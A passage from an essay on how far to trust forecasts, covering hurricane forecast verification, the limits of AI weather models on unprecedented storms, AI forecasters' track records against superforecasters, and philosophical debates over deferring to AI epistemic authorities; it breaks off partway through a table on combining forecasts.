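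Weather forecasting is probably the best example of healthy dependence on forecasts, and most of its advantages come from the institutions around it. Outcomes arrive every day, so a decline in accuracy shows up quickly. Of 100 days with a 10% forecast of rain, about 10 should be wet, give or take 3. If a fault in the system means that about 30 of them are wet, somebody will notice. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, examined several American programs and concluded that weather forecasters can give well-calibrated probabilities for rain and temperature.

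The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) scores its own forecasts every year and publishes the results, including its misses. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) records that in 2025 the center's two-day forecasts of Atlantic storm strength were off by an average of 13.7 knots, missing its target of 10. The report also checks the calibration of the center's 664 forecasts of whether areas of disturbed Atlantic weather would become tropical cyclones. The probabilities for the next two days were generally well calibrated, but over seven days, storms formed more often than forecast when the stated probability was 10 to 30%. These results let users see fairly precisely where the forecasts become less reliable.

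The center is careful about what it concludes from a bad year. Besides the raw error, it calculates skill, which is the percentage by which a forecast beats a simple baseline that uses only past storm behavior and what the current storm has been doing:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

In 2025, forecasts of Atlantic storm strength made 60 or more hours ahead had errors 40 to 50% above their five-year average. The baseline's errors grew by up to 90%, because the storms were unusually hard to predict. Skill is the percentage by which a forecast's error is smaller than the baseline's, so if the forecast error rises from 10 to 15 knots while the baseline's rises from 20 to 38, skill increases from 50% to about 61%. Someone who relied on the forecasts less because their raw errors had grown would have been responding to the difficulty of the season rather than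 the quality of the forecasters.

The baseline also gives an idea of how people would manage without the forecasts. In 2025, the center's two-day forecasts of Atlantic storm positions were off by about 99 km on average, with a skill of 72%, which implies that the baseline was off by roughly 350 km. Neither the public nor a city government could make up that difference by looking at the sky. This dependence is terrible by a strict reading of the recoverability test, but it doesn't seem so because other centers could take over much of the work. Several countries and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) run their own global models. *TIGGE at 20* (Snell, 2026) describes a shared archive that has let researchers compare the centers' forecasts for twenty years. The centers aren't fully independent, since they use many of the same satellites and weather stations, but a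 programming mistake at one is unlikely to appear at all the others.

Weather services also do much of the understanding on the public's behalf. Hardly anyone who boards up their windows could explain how a hurricane model works, but they get a warning about wind and flooding from an agency that is accountable for it. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, describes a trade-off that is awkward for the pure reliabilist. Models can swing back and forth every 6 or 12 hours, so the NHC's forecasters deliberately change their forecasts more gradually. They knowingly accept some loss of accuracy because officials find it hard to plan an evacuation around a forecast that keeps jumping.

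### What AI weather models change

The National Hurricane Center (NHC) first used AI models in its operations in 2025. That season, Google DeepMind's model predicted the paths of Atlantic storms slightly better than the official forecasts up to three days ahead, according to Cangialosi and colleagues. By early September 2026, it was beating the official position forecasts by as much as 30% at five days, Lowry reports. These scores come from hurricane specialists rather than Google, although two people who wrote the NHC's report also co-wrote DeepMind's paper.

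An AI model that predicts one variable well may predict another poorly, even for the same storm. In 2025, ECMWF's AI model was about as good as DeepMind's at predicting where storms would go, but Lowry writes that it was worse than historical averages at predicting how strong they would become. The model's developers have since introduced a correction that cut the strength errors to about a third in tests on the 2025 storms. So far it applies only to single forecasts, while professional forecasters rely more on ensembles, which are sets of many forecasts that show the range of what might happen.

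A bias like this at least shows up in the scores. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) looked for a failure that would not show up there. They studied "gray swans", events that are physically possible but stronger than anything in a model's training data. Nobody can test a model on storms that haven't happened, so they removed strong storms from the training data, which made ordinary Category 5 storms unprecedented for the model.

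Researchers used FourCastNet, an AI weather model that learns from a reconstruction of the world's weather between 1979 and 2015. They deleted every snapshot from one training set in which the air pressure fell below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics. This removed nearly all cyclones of Category 3 and above, and a quarter of the data. For comparison, they used the full data and a set that was equally small but still contained the strong storms. They trained five copies of the model on each set and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

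The copies whose training data included strong storms did fairly well, though they tended to underestimate the storms' strength. The others failed badly. In 2023 the winds of Hurricane Lee increased by 85 miles per hour in one day. Every forecast from these copies showed Lee weakening at first and then slowly recovering to a moderate Category 3, and nothing in the output indicated a problem. They were about as good as the rest on ordinary weather worldwide, on weak cyclones and on the paths of the strongest ones, so a user who checked their average scores would have had no reason to worry.

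That user would probably also have misjudged where the model's domain ended. The training data still included deep low-pressure storms outside the tropics, but these didn't help, apparently because different physics drives them. But when Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones only from the Western Pacific, or only from the North Atlantic, the model could still predict that storms there would intensify, and many of its forecasts reached Category 5. It seems to have learned from similar storms in other oceans.

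Checking whether the forecasts made physical sense would not have exposed the failure either. In a real cyclone, the pull toward the low-pressure center roughly balances the forces that push the circling air outward. FourCastNet's forecasts broke this balance within about 200 km of the center whether or not its training data included strong storms, so this check would have flagged the good forecasts along with the bad ones.

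Sun and colleagues tested only one model, which they chose partly because it took little compute to train, but they expect the problem to affect other models that learn in the same way. Newer models are much better at forecasting extreme storms. Alet and colleagues added a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones to their training data, and their model predicted wind strength better than a specialized American hurricane model. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that FGN, another AI model from DeepMind, forecast storm locations better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms from 2025, although it still underestimated the winds.

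Alet and colleagues think their results challenge the view that machine learning performs poorly on extreme events. The results do challenge it for the kinds of extremes already in the data. But their database includes Category 5 storms, so good results on more of them don't show how the model would handle a storm stronger than any in its training data. The best argument for wanting to understand how a forecaster works is that this can give us some reason to trust it in conditions nobody has seen. We have such a reason with a physics-based model because its equations hold for strong storms as well as weak ones. That isn't a guarantee, since these models also contain approximations that people tuned to past weather. With an AI model, there is less to go on besides its record, which can't include unprecedented storms.

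AI models have strengthened the system of independent checks in one way. Their errors differ from those of physics-based models, so combining the two makes forecasts more accurate. When Alet and colleagues added their model to the blends of older models that the NHC uses, errors in position fell by 28% on average and errors in strength by 6%. At longer lead times, the old blend still predicted strength better than the AI model alone.

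But the AI models depend on the physics-based systems they outperform. Each AI forecast starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, which ECMWF produces by combining observations with a short physics-based forecast. An error in that estimate affects the AI forecast too. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a real-time trial of an AI system that works directly from observations, which could eventually end this dependence. Until such a system has proved reliable, a government that closed its physics-based models because AI forecasts are more accurate would lose both its fallback and one of the inputs to the AI forecasts.

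LLM forecasters are harder to examine in this way. Each copy of FourCastNet took about a week to train on four processors, so Sun and colleagues could train 25 of them and choose what to leave out of the training data. It would be very expensive to train a leading LLM on text that never mentions a bank run and then test whether it could predict one. People who rely on LLM forecasters mostly have to learn where the models fail by checking their forecasts on real questions.

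## What an AI forecaster's track record can and cannot show

Few people will score hundreds of forecasts before they trust an AI forecaster, so most have to judge it by evidence that others have collected. In *Experts*, Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, how people who assess experts rate them (including their credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

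Most of this evidence is weak for AI forecasters. Goldman thought that a novice who can't follow the arguments could still notice which expert handles objections better, but an LLM can fluently defend 7% or 30% and smoothly answer any objection you raise. Several AI systems may agree only because they used the same articles. Nobody licenses AI forecasters, so the nearest thing to a credential is a high place on a leaderboard, which is a track record that someone else compiled. A company's interest in selling you forecasts is a reason to be careful, but it doesn't show how accurate they are.

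A track record is useful because a novice can often check it without expertise. In Goldman's example, a layperson can't follow an astronomer's calculations but can look at the sky on the day of a predicted eclipse. Many expert claims never become this easy to check. A patient, for example, may not know even years later whether a treatment helped. A forecast with a clear question and a date becomes easy to check once that date arrives.

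Interpreting a forecaster's whole record is harder than checking one eclipse prediction, because readers need to know which questions the forecaster answered and what information it could access before answering. Headlines about AI beating humans usually omit these details.

### The record so far

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions come from data series such as stock prices and conflict statistics, and half from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. In July 2026, the top AI system was Cassi's. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one between them would appear by chance 41% of the time (p = 0.41). For the leading entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14 to 16%. These figures are too high to rule out equal accuracy, but they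 don't establish it, because a test with too few questions can miss a real difference.

Metaculus runs a more direct contest, in which ten professional forecasters and a team of bots answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcomes. The organizers hide the professionals' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. If an event happens, the bot team's score is 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability). If it doesn't, the formula uses the probabilities they gave to "no". Zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. For example, if the bots give an event a 60% chance, the professionals give it 70% and it happens, the bots score about −15.

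| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | p = 0.935 for the difference from zero |

In mid-2025 Metaculus saw no clear trend, and the bots had just had their worst result. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. By spring 2026 the shortfall was about 1%. The spring interval is probably the most informative result in the table, because it suggests any remaining advantage for the professionals was under 5 points. This is evidence that the gap had closed, or nearly closed, on this kind of question.

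These scores are for a team of bots, but someone who buys a forecast usually buys it from one system. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* explains that the organizers picked the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions, then took the median of their forecasts (or an average, for numerical questions). Nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot that season. Wilson reports that only four did in the summer, but a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. So a combination of the best bots matched the professionals, while a typical bot was considerably worse. Buyers also can't use the results to choose among the best bots, because none of the top ten had a clear lead in the spring.

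In 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that LLMs couldn't compete with the best humans. He changed his mind in August 2026, when AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to people and bots. He compares such results to exhibition matches and doesn't think they show that AI is necessarily equal to human forecasters. He also works with Preseen, one of the companies whose systems compete, so he has a stake in the question.

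### Is the human baseline out of date?

The superforecasters on ForecastBench made their predictions in July 2024, and the AI systems have kept improving since. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that this makes the claim of parity misleading. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but it is right about the date. The Forecasting Research Institute lists the same problem as a caveat and says its statistical extrapolation becomes less reliable over time.

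The extrapolation is necessary because the humans and the current AI systems answered different questions. A forecaster with a worse Brier score (the average squared error, so lower is better) may have had harder questions. For questions from forecasting platforms, ForecastBench therefore subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compares the adjusted scores. On the 57 such questions that have resolved since 39 superforecasters answered them, the superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market 0.1003, for an adjusted score of −0.0173. Cassi's system has an adjusted score of −0.0220 on its own questions. It is ahead by less than 0.005, about half of what FutureSearch considers a substantial advantage.

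This comparison assumes that it is equally hard to beat the market by a given amount on both sets of questions. Dominus finds that this is false in general, because the average forecaster does relatively better when the market is unsure. But correcting for the mix of questions the superforecasters happened to get changed their score by only 0.0006. The age of the baseline is a more serious problem, because no correction can show how well the same people would do today with current AI tools.

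Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, while its clients get teams that discuss a question and revise their answer. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* complained that the benchmark puts the AI at a disadvantage, because it compares one AI with the median of a crowd of superforecasters, and a crowd's median usually beats its individual members. Both objections are reasonable, but the second matters less for a system like Cassi's, which combines many forecasts.

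The Metaculus series answers part of Good Judgment's objection, because its professionals make new forecasts every season, have three days for each question, and can see and discuss each other's forecasts. In July 2026 Good Judgment cited these tournaments as evidence that the professionals led "by a large margin". That was correct at the time, but the spring results came out in September under the title *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*. A result that close would be hard to explain by outdated human forecasts or by forecasters working alone.

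The complaint about the questions remains. Good Judgment's clients ask about new geopolitical situations and emerging risks on which there is little data, whereas ForecastBench has included a question on whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. Good Judgment says that LLMs haven't matched superforecasters in its client work, but it calls the sample small and gives no scores. The Forecasting Research Institute promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 and does not seem to have published results by early December. A new round would update the baseline, but it won't settle whether the results apply to clients' questions unless the benchmark's questions change too.

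### How much of the score comes from market prices?

ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price from ten days before the forecast is due. An earlier model, GPT-4.5, made forecasts that correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw. Good Judgment complains that nobody has established whether the top systems do their own forecasting or mostly repeat the market. This matters to users because many of the questions they care about have no market.

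Dominus used more than 423,000 resolved forecasts to try to measure how much seeing the market price improves an AI's forecasts. ForecastBench's organizers run their own baseline models twice on the same questions, once with the price in the prompt and once without it. The benchmark now reports scores on the Brier Index. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* explains that always answering 50% earns 50 points on this index and perfect foresight earns 100.

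| Forecaster, on market questions | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| Baseline models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price unchanged | 70.93 |
| Superforecasters, who also saw the price | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The baseline models did barely better than answering 50% to everything when they weren't given the price, and worse than repeating the price when they were. Dominus compared 527 entries with the price and found 442 significantly worse and none significantly better, after correcting for the chance that some of the 527 tests would look significant by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters do beat the price if one tests only those two (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017). Testing only them seems fair, since other people had singled out both before Dominus made the comparison.

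This doesn't show that AI forecasters just copy markets. Dominus warns that a forecast can resemble a price without coming from it, and the teams that enter systems don't publish what those systems read. Two accurate forecasters will often agree without either copying the other. Half of the market questions also had prices within 5 percentage points of 0% or 100%, where even independent forecasters have little room to disagree.

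The 51.5 is also a poor guide to the systems people use. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, ForecastBench's baseline models get no news and make only one forecast per question. Without the price, such a model has only what it learned in training, so the 16-point gain shows that current information is valuable, but not how well a system that can search the news would do without the price.

Alur and colleagues tested this by blocking their system's access to the main prediction markets. On 1,610 questions drawn from heavily traded markets, the system had a Brier score of 0.126, worse than the market's 0.111. But a weighted average of the two, with about a third of the weight on the AI, scored 0.106, better than either alone. Adding the AI forecast should not have helped if it were only a noisier version of the market price. On an easier set of 76 ForecastBench questions, the system beat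 the market without seeing the price, scoring 0.085 to the market's 0.096. Tests on past questions have problems of their own, but these results are good evidence that an AI forecast can contain information the market has missed.

Good Judgment's summary of a Financial Times test gives a less favorable example. An AI system did as well as the market at forecasting Federal Reserve interest rate decisions but, according to its rationales, relied heavily on market-based trackers. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters gave a cut a 100% chance, while the market-implied probability was in the low 90s. The Fed did cut rates, but that one outcome favors a 100% forecast over a 92% forecast by a likelihood ratio of less than 1.1 to 1. Good Judgment's claim that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market over many meetings would be stronger evidence, if true.

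If a user's question has a market, it is sensible to compare the AI forecast with the market price, which is free. If it doesn't, the results to look for are from tests in which the AI could not see market prices.

### How many outcomes does it take?

Suppose you suspect that an AI forecaster is overconfident, so that events it puts at 70% happen only 60% of the time. You want a test that rarely accuses a calibrated forecaster (5% of the time) and usually catches an overconfident one (80% of the time). Statisticians call these 5% significance and 80% power. The number of resolved forecasts you need is roughly

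n = [(1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.7 − 0.6)]² ≈ 172

The square roots measure how much single outcomes vary when the true rate is 70% or 60%, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the multipliers that correspond to 5% and 80%. With 172 forecasts at 70%, about 120 of the events should happen, and the test signals a problem if 108 or fewer do. If the true rate is 60%, the expected number is 103, and the actual count will be 108 or lower about four times out of five.

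All of these forecasts have to be near 70%. If only one in ten is, you need about 1,700 in total, or fewer if the forecaster is overconfident at every level and you test all the forecasts together. Smaller errors take many more forecasts to detect. You need about 680 to show that events given a 70% chance happen 65% of the time, and nearly 1,000 to show that events given a 1% chance happen 2% of the time, an error that could matter a lot to an insurer.

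The calculation also assumes that the outcomes are independent. The outcomes of thirty Senate races on the same night are not independent, because one unexpected shift in the national mood can make most of the forecasts wrong together. If forecasts come in groups of ten and the outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.3, you need 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as many forecasts, or about 640 instead of 172. Metaculus gives some related questions less weight for this reason.

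Comparing two good forecasters takes even more questions. The spring tournament had 99 shared questions, and its interval implies that the score varied by about 18 points from one question to the next. With that much variation, confirming a true gap of 1.25 points with 80% power would take roughly 1,650 shared questions. At about 100 questions per tournament and three tournaments a year, that would take more than five years, and by then these bots would no longer be in use. Bot makers can even change their systems during a tournament, so a track record may partly reflect an older version, and users have to assume that the new one is at least as good.

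One shortcut is to test the current version on thousands of questions that have already resolved, which forecasters call backtesting. But the system may find out what happened. Alur and colleagues report that a harmless search such as "Google stock price analysis" can return an article that gives away the answer, even when the search tool is set to exclude anything newer than a certain date. They estimate that about 1.65% of their search results leaked information from after the cutoff. To see how much this could matter, they assumed that the system had no skill on any question with five or more suspicious results, and its Brier score worsened only from 0.1159 to 0.1166.

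That is reassuring about one carefully built system, but less so about others, whose builders may not have looked for leaks. A model can also remember outcomes from its training, and telling it to forget them doesn't work well. *AI forecasting in 2026* says that several earlier claims that AI had matched superforecasters rest on backtests that nobody had reliably reproduced on large samples of live questions. It seems sensible to treat a company's advertised backtest as a reason to look for live results, and to give even a small live test a lot of weight if someone outside the company chose the questions.

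### Questions the record doesn't cover

Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions about whether something will happen, or how large a number will be, within a few months. People making decisions often want to know what will happen *if* they do something, which is a conditional question. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions roughly a year earlier, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to in November 2026 thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on these questions and would improve gradually. They weren't willing to guess whether it was better than an average smart person.

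Records on conditional questions also grow slowly. A forecast of what will happen to crime if a city cuts its police budget can't be scored unless the city cuts it. A forecaster who gives conditional forecasts for ten policies may get feedback on only one.

Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead someone who wants to know about causes. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the economy is already heading for trouble, and that the opposition wins 70% of the time if it is and 40% of the time if it isn't, but that the winner makes no difference to the economy. The opposition then wins 52% of the time, and the chance of a bad economy given that it wins is 0.28 / 0.52, or 54%. If it loses, the chance is 0.12 / 0.48, or 25%. A voter who concludes from these two accurate forecasts that the opposition would wreck the economy is wrong.

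One remedy is to ask for a separate forecast for each possible state of the economy before the election. In this example, the difference between the parties would disappear. There may be ten such factors, which means about a thousand combinations. Human forecasters would refuse to make that many forecasts, but an AI system can do it for somewhat more money. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something similar, though no studies show how well it works. Such studies are difficult because history happens only once. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore using Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. Good results there would be encouraging, but they might not carry over to national economies, which lack the fixed rules that an AI can learn in a game.

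Distant dates are a simpler but possibly worse problem. The spring tournament's questions resolved between January and May 2026, and no LLM forecaster has existed long enough to have a ten-year record. Skill at forecasting three months ahead might partly carry over to forecasts about 2040, since both involve finding good base rates and reading evidence carefully. But someone forecasting three months ahead can often assume that little will change, which is a much worse assumption over fourteen years. Users can get some evidence earlier by asking about steps along the way, such as whether a nasal spray against colds will enter a large trial by 2028. If a system keeps getting those steps wrong, its forecasts probably shouldn't have much influence on beliefs about 2040.

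Forecasters have a bad record on AI progress. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. In November, an AI-assisted proof settled one of them, the Riemann hypothesis.

One such miss is substantial but not overwhelming evidence, favoring someone who said 30% over someone who said 5% by 6 to 1. Alexander describes a more worrying pattern, in which top forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. A good forecaster should miss in both directions. But these misses aren't independent, since one wrong assumption about the overall pace could produce dozens of them, and some experts deny that there is a problem at all. Still, anyone who reads a low AI forecast for a surprising AI achievement has good reason to raise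 it, though much less basis for deciding by how much.

A single average over all subjects can hide poor performance on one of them. If one question in twenty is about AI, a forecaster could do terribly on those questions and still have an excellent overall score. People who use forecasts mostly for one subject should ask for the scores on that subject, even though the smaller sample makes those scores noisier.

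### Checks that need no outcomes

For distant or unusual questions, we can at least test whether a system's forecasts are consistent with each other. If a forecaster gives each of the two main American parties a 60% chance of winning the same presidential election, at least one of those probabilities is too high, whoever wins. A trader could sell the forecaster two contracts for 60 cents each, one for each party, that pay $1 if that party wins. The trader would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) generalizes this test by measuring inconsistency as the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts.

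They wrote groups of logically related questions, put each question to the forecaster separately and calculated this profit. Since LLMs give slightly different answers each time, they allowed small discrepancies and counted a failure only when the inconsistency was at least about as large as giving two parties chances that add up to 110%. They then measured the correlation between inconsistency and Brier scores across a range of LLM forecasters, using questions from forecasting platforms and others they generated from news articles. A correlation near 1 means that the more consistent forecasters were also more accurate.

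| Check | Rule | Correlation, platform questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Same question in other words, same answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks together | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check correlated strongly with Brier scores, while the simple checks were unreliable. This makes sense, because a forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the negation and paraphrase checks perfectly, but the conditional check is harder to pass without some understanding of how events are connected. Part of the correlation reflects that better models are better at most things. But errors on a general knowledge exam had correlations of only 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores, so the conditional check seems to measure something more specific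 than general ability.

Consistency is much easier to fake than accuracy. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that answers related questions and adjusts its answers to make them more consistent. This improved its consistency on the checks it had adjusted for, but didn't reliably improve its consistency on other checks or its accuracy. If companies start to advertise consistency scores, they will have a reason to optimize for them, and the scores will then be weaker evidence.

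The models in the study were also from 2024. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of the time, failed the negation check on 58% of the platform questions. De Neufville writes that AI forecasters now understand that probabilities add up to 100%. The simplest checks therefore probably no longer separate good systems from mediocre ones, and the correlations in the table may not hold for current systems. Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028. Once those questions resolve, researchers can test whether consistency predicted accuracy several years ahead.

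A user can run the conditional check on a forecast they care about. For example, the system that gave a 7% chance that colds will halve by 2040 might, when asked separately, give a 50% chance that regulators will approve an effective nasal spray by 2035 and a 25% chance that colds will halve if they do. Together, those two answers imply at least a 12.5% chance that colds will halve, which contradicts the 7%. The extra forecasts cost about $16 and take ten minutes. They show that at least one of the three numbers is wrong, but not which one.

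## Whether a forecast should replace your own judgment or be weighed with it

A good track record can show that an AI forecaster is usually more accurate than you are, but it doesn't tell you how much weight to give your own opinion. Someone who starts at 40%, sees an AI forecast of 10% and moves to 15% is still giving their own view a weight of one sixth. Some philosophers think this weight should be zero if the other forecaster really is better, a view they call preemption. Others hold the total evidence view, which treats a better judge's opinion as one strong piece of evidence to weigh with everything else you know.

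### The track record argument

The best-known argument for preemption comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who was writing about political authority. Linda Zagzebski later applied it to belief, and *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger, 2022) surveys the debate that followed. Suppose an adviser answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time and you manage 70%. You lean toward the adviser's answers but keep your own when you feel strongly enough. You are then right as often as the adviser when you end up with their answer, but less often when you keep your own. You can therefore match the adviser's record only by adopting their answer every time, and Zagzebski concludes that an authority's belief should replace your other reasons.

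Deferring to the adviser seems correct when picking an answer, at least for people who can't tell when the adviser is wrong. Overriding it helps only if you are right in more than half of those cases, and feeling sure is poor evidence that you are. Anyone who thinks they can do this could record their overrides and check how often they were right.

But forecasters have to give probabilities, and then the argument for ignoring your own opinion fails. Suppose the adviser is right 80% of the time and you are right 70% of the time, your mistakes are independent, and yes and no are equally common. If you both answer yes, the odds of yes are 0.8 × 0.7 to 0.2 × 0.3, a probability of 90%. If the adviser answers yes and you answer no, the odds are 0.8 × 0.3 to 0.2 × 0.7, a probability of 63%. The adviser's answer is more likely to be right in both cases, but your opinion should change how confident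 you are in it. If you ignored your opinion and always gave the adviser's answer a probability of 80%, your expected Brier score would be 0.160. Using both opinions improves it to 0.143 (lower is better).

That gain disappears if the adviser has already taken into account everything you know. Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* uses this possibility to make a different argument for preemption. A pupil, Sara, learns from her teacher that, according to Einstein, there is no absolute fact about whether two events happen at the same time. Her everyday experience seems to count against this. But Einstein had the same kind of experience, and he was much better at judging what it was worth. If Sara adjusts his conclusion to reflect her experience, she will either count the same evidence twice or make a mistake that he avoided. Grundmann compares her experience to seeing an object under a red lamp.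 Once you know about the lamp, the object still looks red, but its appearance is no longer evidence that it is red.

Grundmann's argument applies only if you have no reason to think that you hold relevant evidence the expert lacks, that the expert relied on considerations from outside their field, or that equally rational people could draw different conclusions from the same evidence. He thinks laypeople and experts typically meet these conditions. They are less clearly met in forecasting. Two careful forecasters who read the same articles can easily end up at 7% and 10%, and nobody can show that either is irrational. Whether you hold evidence the AI lacks depends on who you are and what you are asking. Most people have nothing to add to a forecast about the common cold, but a manager who asks whether their own project will finish on time knows things that no search engine can find.

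Grundmann accepts that we can't reject an expert's claim just because it seems absurd. Most people expect that adding 12 meters to a rope tied tightly around the equator would leave almost no gap between the rope and the ground, but the gap would be about 1.9 meters all the way around. But he allows people to reject a claim on grounds that don't depend on the expert's subject, such as disagreement from other experts or a contradiction within the claim. So even a strict believer in preemption could dismiss a system that gives both parties a 60% chance of winning the same election, since seeing the contradiction takes no knowledge of politics.

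Jäger doubts that we can generally assume an expert has considered our reasons. He retells a story from the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a flight that would pass one point at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by a different route, gave no explanation and took off. Bocheński followed, though he had good reasons for his plan that the instructor may never have considered.

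### Can an AI forecaster be an authority?

Both sides of this debate are concerned with authorities, and some philosophers deny that an AI system can be one. Jäger's definition requires an authority to have a substantial advantage over the person who defers, so an adviser who is right 80% of the time is not normally an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time. By this standard, a system that roughly matches superforecasters could be an authority for most people but not for superforecasters.

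Rico Hauswald's *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025) discusses the arguments for and against counting AI systems as epistemic authorities. Hauswald has defended a functional view, on which an authority must be in a better position to provide reliable knowledge. An AI system could qualify on this view without having beliefs. Accepting AI systems as authorities doesn't commit anyone to preemption, which means replacing your own judgment with the authority's. Jäger lists Hauswald among the philosophers who think preemption is never the right response, even to a human expert.

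In *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), Ferrario, Facchini and Termine argue that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities, which AI systems lack no matter how accurate they are. They think a person who has learned to use an AI system well can form a kind of hybrid with it that can be both an expert and an authority. In *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (2025), Mizrahi objects that an LLM can't be an authority if nobody can hold it responsible for what it produces.

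None of this makes much difference to the weight a forecast deserves. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) points out that people regularly grant epistemic authority to a calculator, and nobody thinks calculators understand arithmetic. If a system without understanding makes smaller errors than you do, its forecasts should count for more than your own guesses. The lack of understanding matters more on questions unlike any in the system's record. The hybrid describes an analyst who has used a system for years and knows where it fails better than it describes someone who types in a question and copies down the answer.

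### Lange's argument against AI preemption

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) accepts that some AI systems could be authorities, but thinks the standard objections to preemption (replacing your own judgment with an authority's) become more serious when the authority is an AI. One objection is that authorities may not have considered what you know. Lange expects that users who have seen an AI system succeed many times will assume it has considered what they know. This seems right about AI forecasters, since a rationale with 212 sources looks complete.

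Jennifer Lackey raises another objection. Someone who grew up among extremists will choose extremists as authorities, and once the extremists' opinions have replaced their own reasons, they have nothing left to question them with. Lange worries that an AI authority could be even harder to escape, because AI systems also influence what people read and don't show hesitation or self-doubt as a human expert might. These objections are less convincing for forecasts. A forecaster expresses doubt by giving a probability, and people can score its forecasts once the outcomes are known, which they can't do with most of what extremists teach. But the 7% alone doesn't show that another run might have returned 12%.

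Lange also objects that preemption makes people give up their own reasons and get none in return. He describes a doctor who adopts an AI system's diagnosis without knowing which features of the case led to it. AI forecasters supply reasons, so the loss is smaller, although the written reasons may not be what produced the forecast.

His alternative is to defer to a reliable AI system by default, but to withhold or reconsider deference in four situations:

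- The question is outside the domain in which the system has proved itself.
- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
- You have independent reasons that the AI plausibly didn't consider.

Despite the different labels, this view is fairly close to Grundmann's. He also thinks you should stop deferring when you have evidence the expert lacks, and he counts disagreement among experts as a reason to doubt one of them. In ordinary cases, you would adopt the AI forecast under either view.

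Lange's rules are harder to apply to probabilities than to diagnoses. Two forecasters almost never give exactly the same number, so if 7% and 8.8% counted as disagreement, you would hardly ever defer to anyone. The rules also don't specify how far to move your estimate once you have a reason not to defer completely. Jarczewski (2025), in *Making sense of epistemic authority*, asks what we still owe to people who know more than we do if we reject preemption. For numerical forecasts, statistics gives a fairly precise answer.

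### How much weight your own estimate deserves

In 1969 the economists John Bates and Clive Granger worked out how to combine two forecasts of the same quantity. Suppose you and an AI system both estimate the share of the vote that a candidate will get. Neither of you is too high or too low on average. Your typical error is s_h, the AI's is s_a, and r is the correlation between your errors. It is 1 if you always miss in the same direction and in proportion, and 0 if your errors are unrelated. If you give your own estimate a weight of w and the AI's a weight of 1 − w, the average squared error of the combination is

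w² s_h² + (1 − w)² s_a² + 2w(1 − w) r s_h s_a

This is smallest when

w = (s_a² − r s_h s_a) / (s_h² + s_a² − 2 r s_h s_a)

Suppose your typical error is 10 percentage points and the AI's is 6. If r is 0.2, the best weight on your own estimate is (36 − 12) / (136 − 24), or 21%. If r is 0.6, the top of the fraction becomes 36 − 36, so the best weight is zero. The table shows the weights for other values of r, and for someone whose typical error is only 7 points.

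| Correlation of errors | Your weight (your error is 10) | Error of the combination | Your weight (your error is 7) | Error of the combination |
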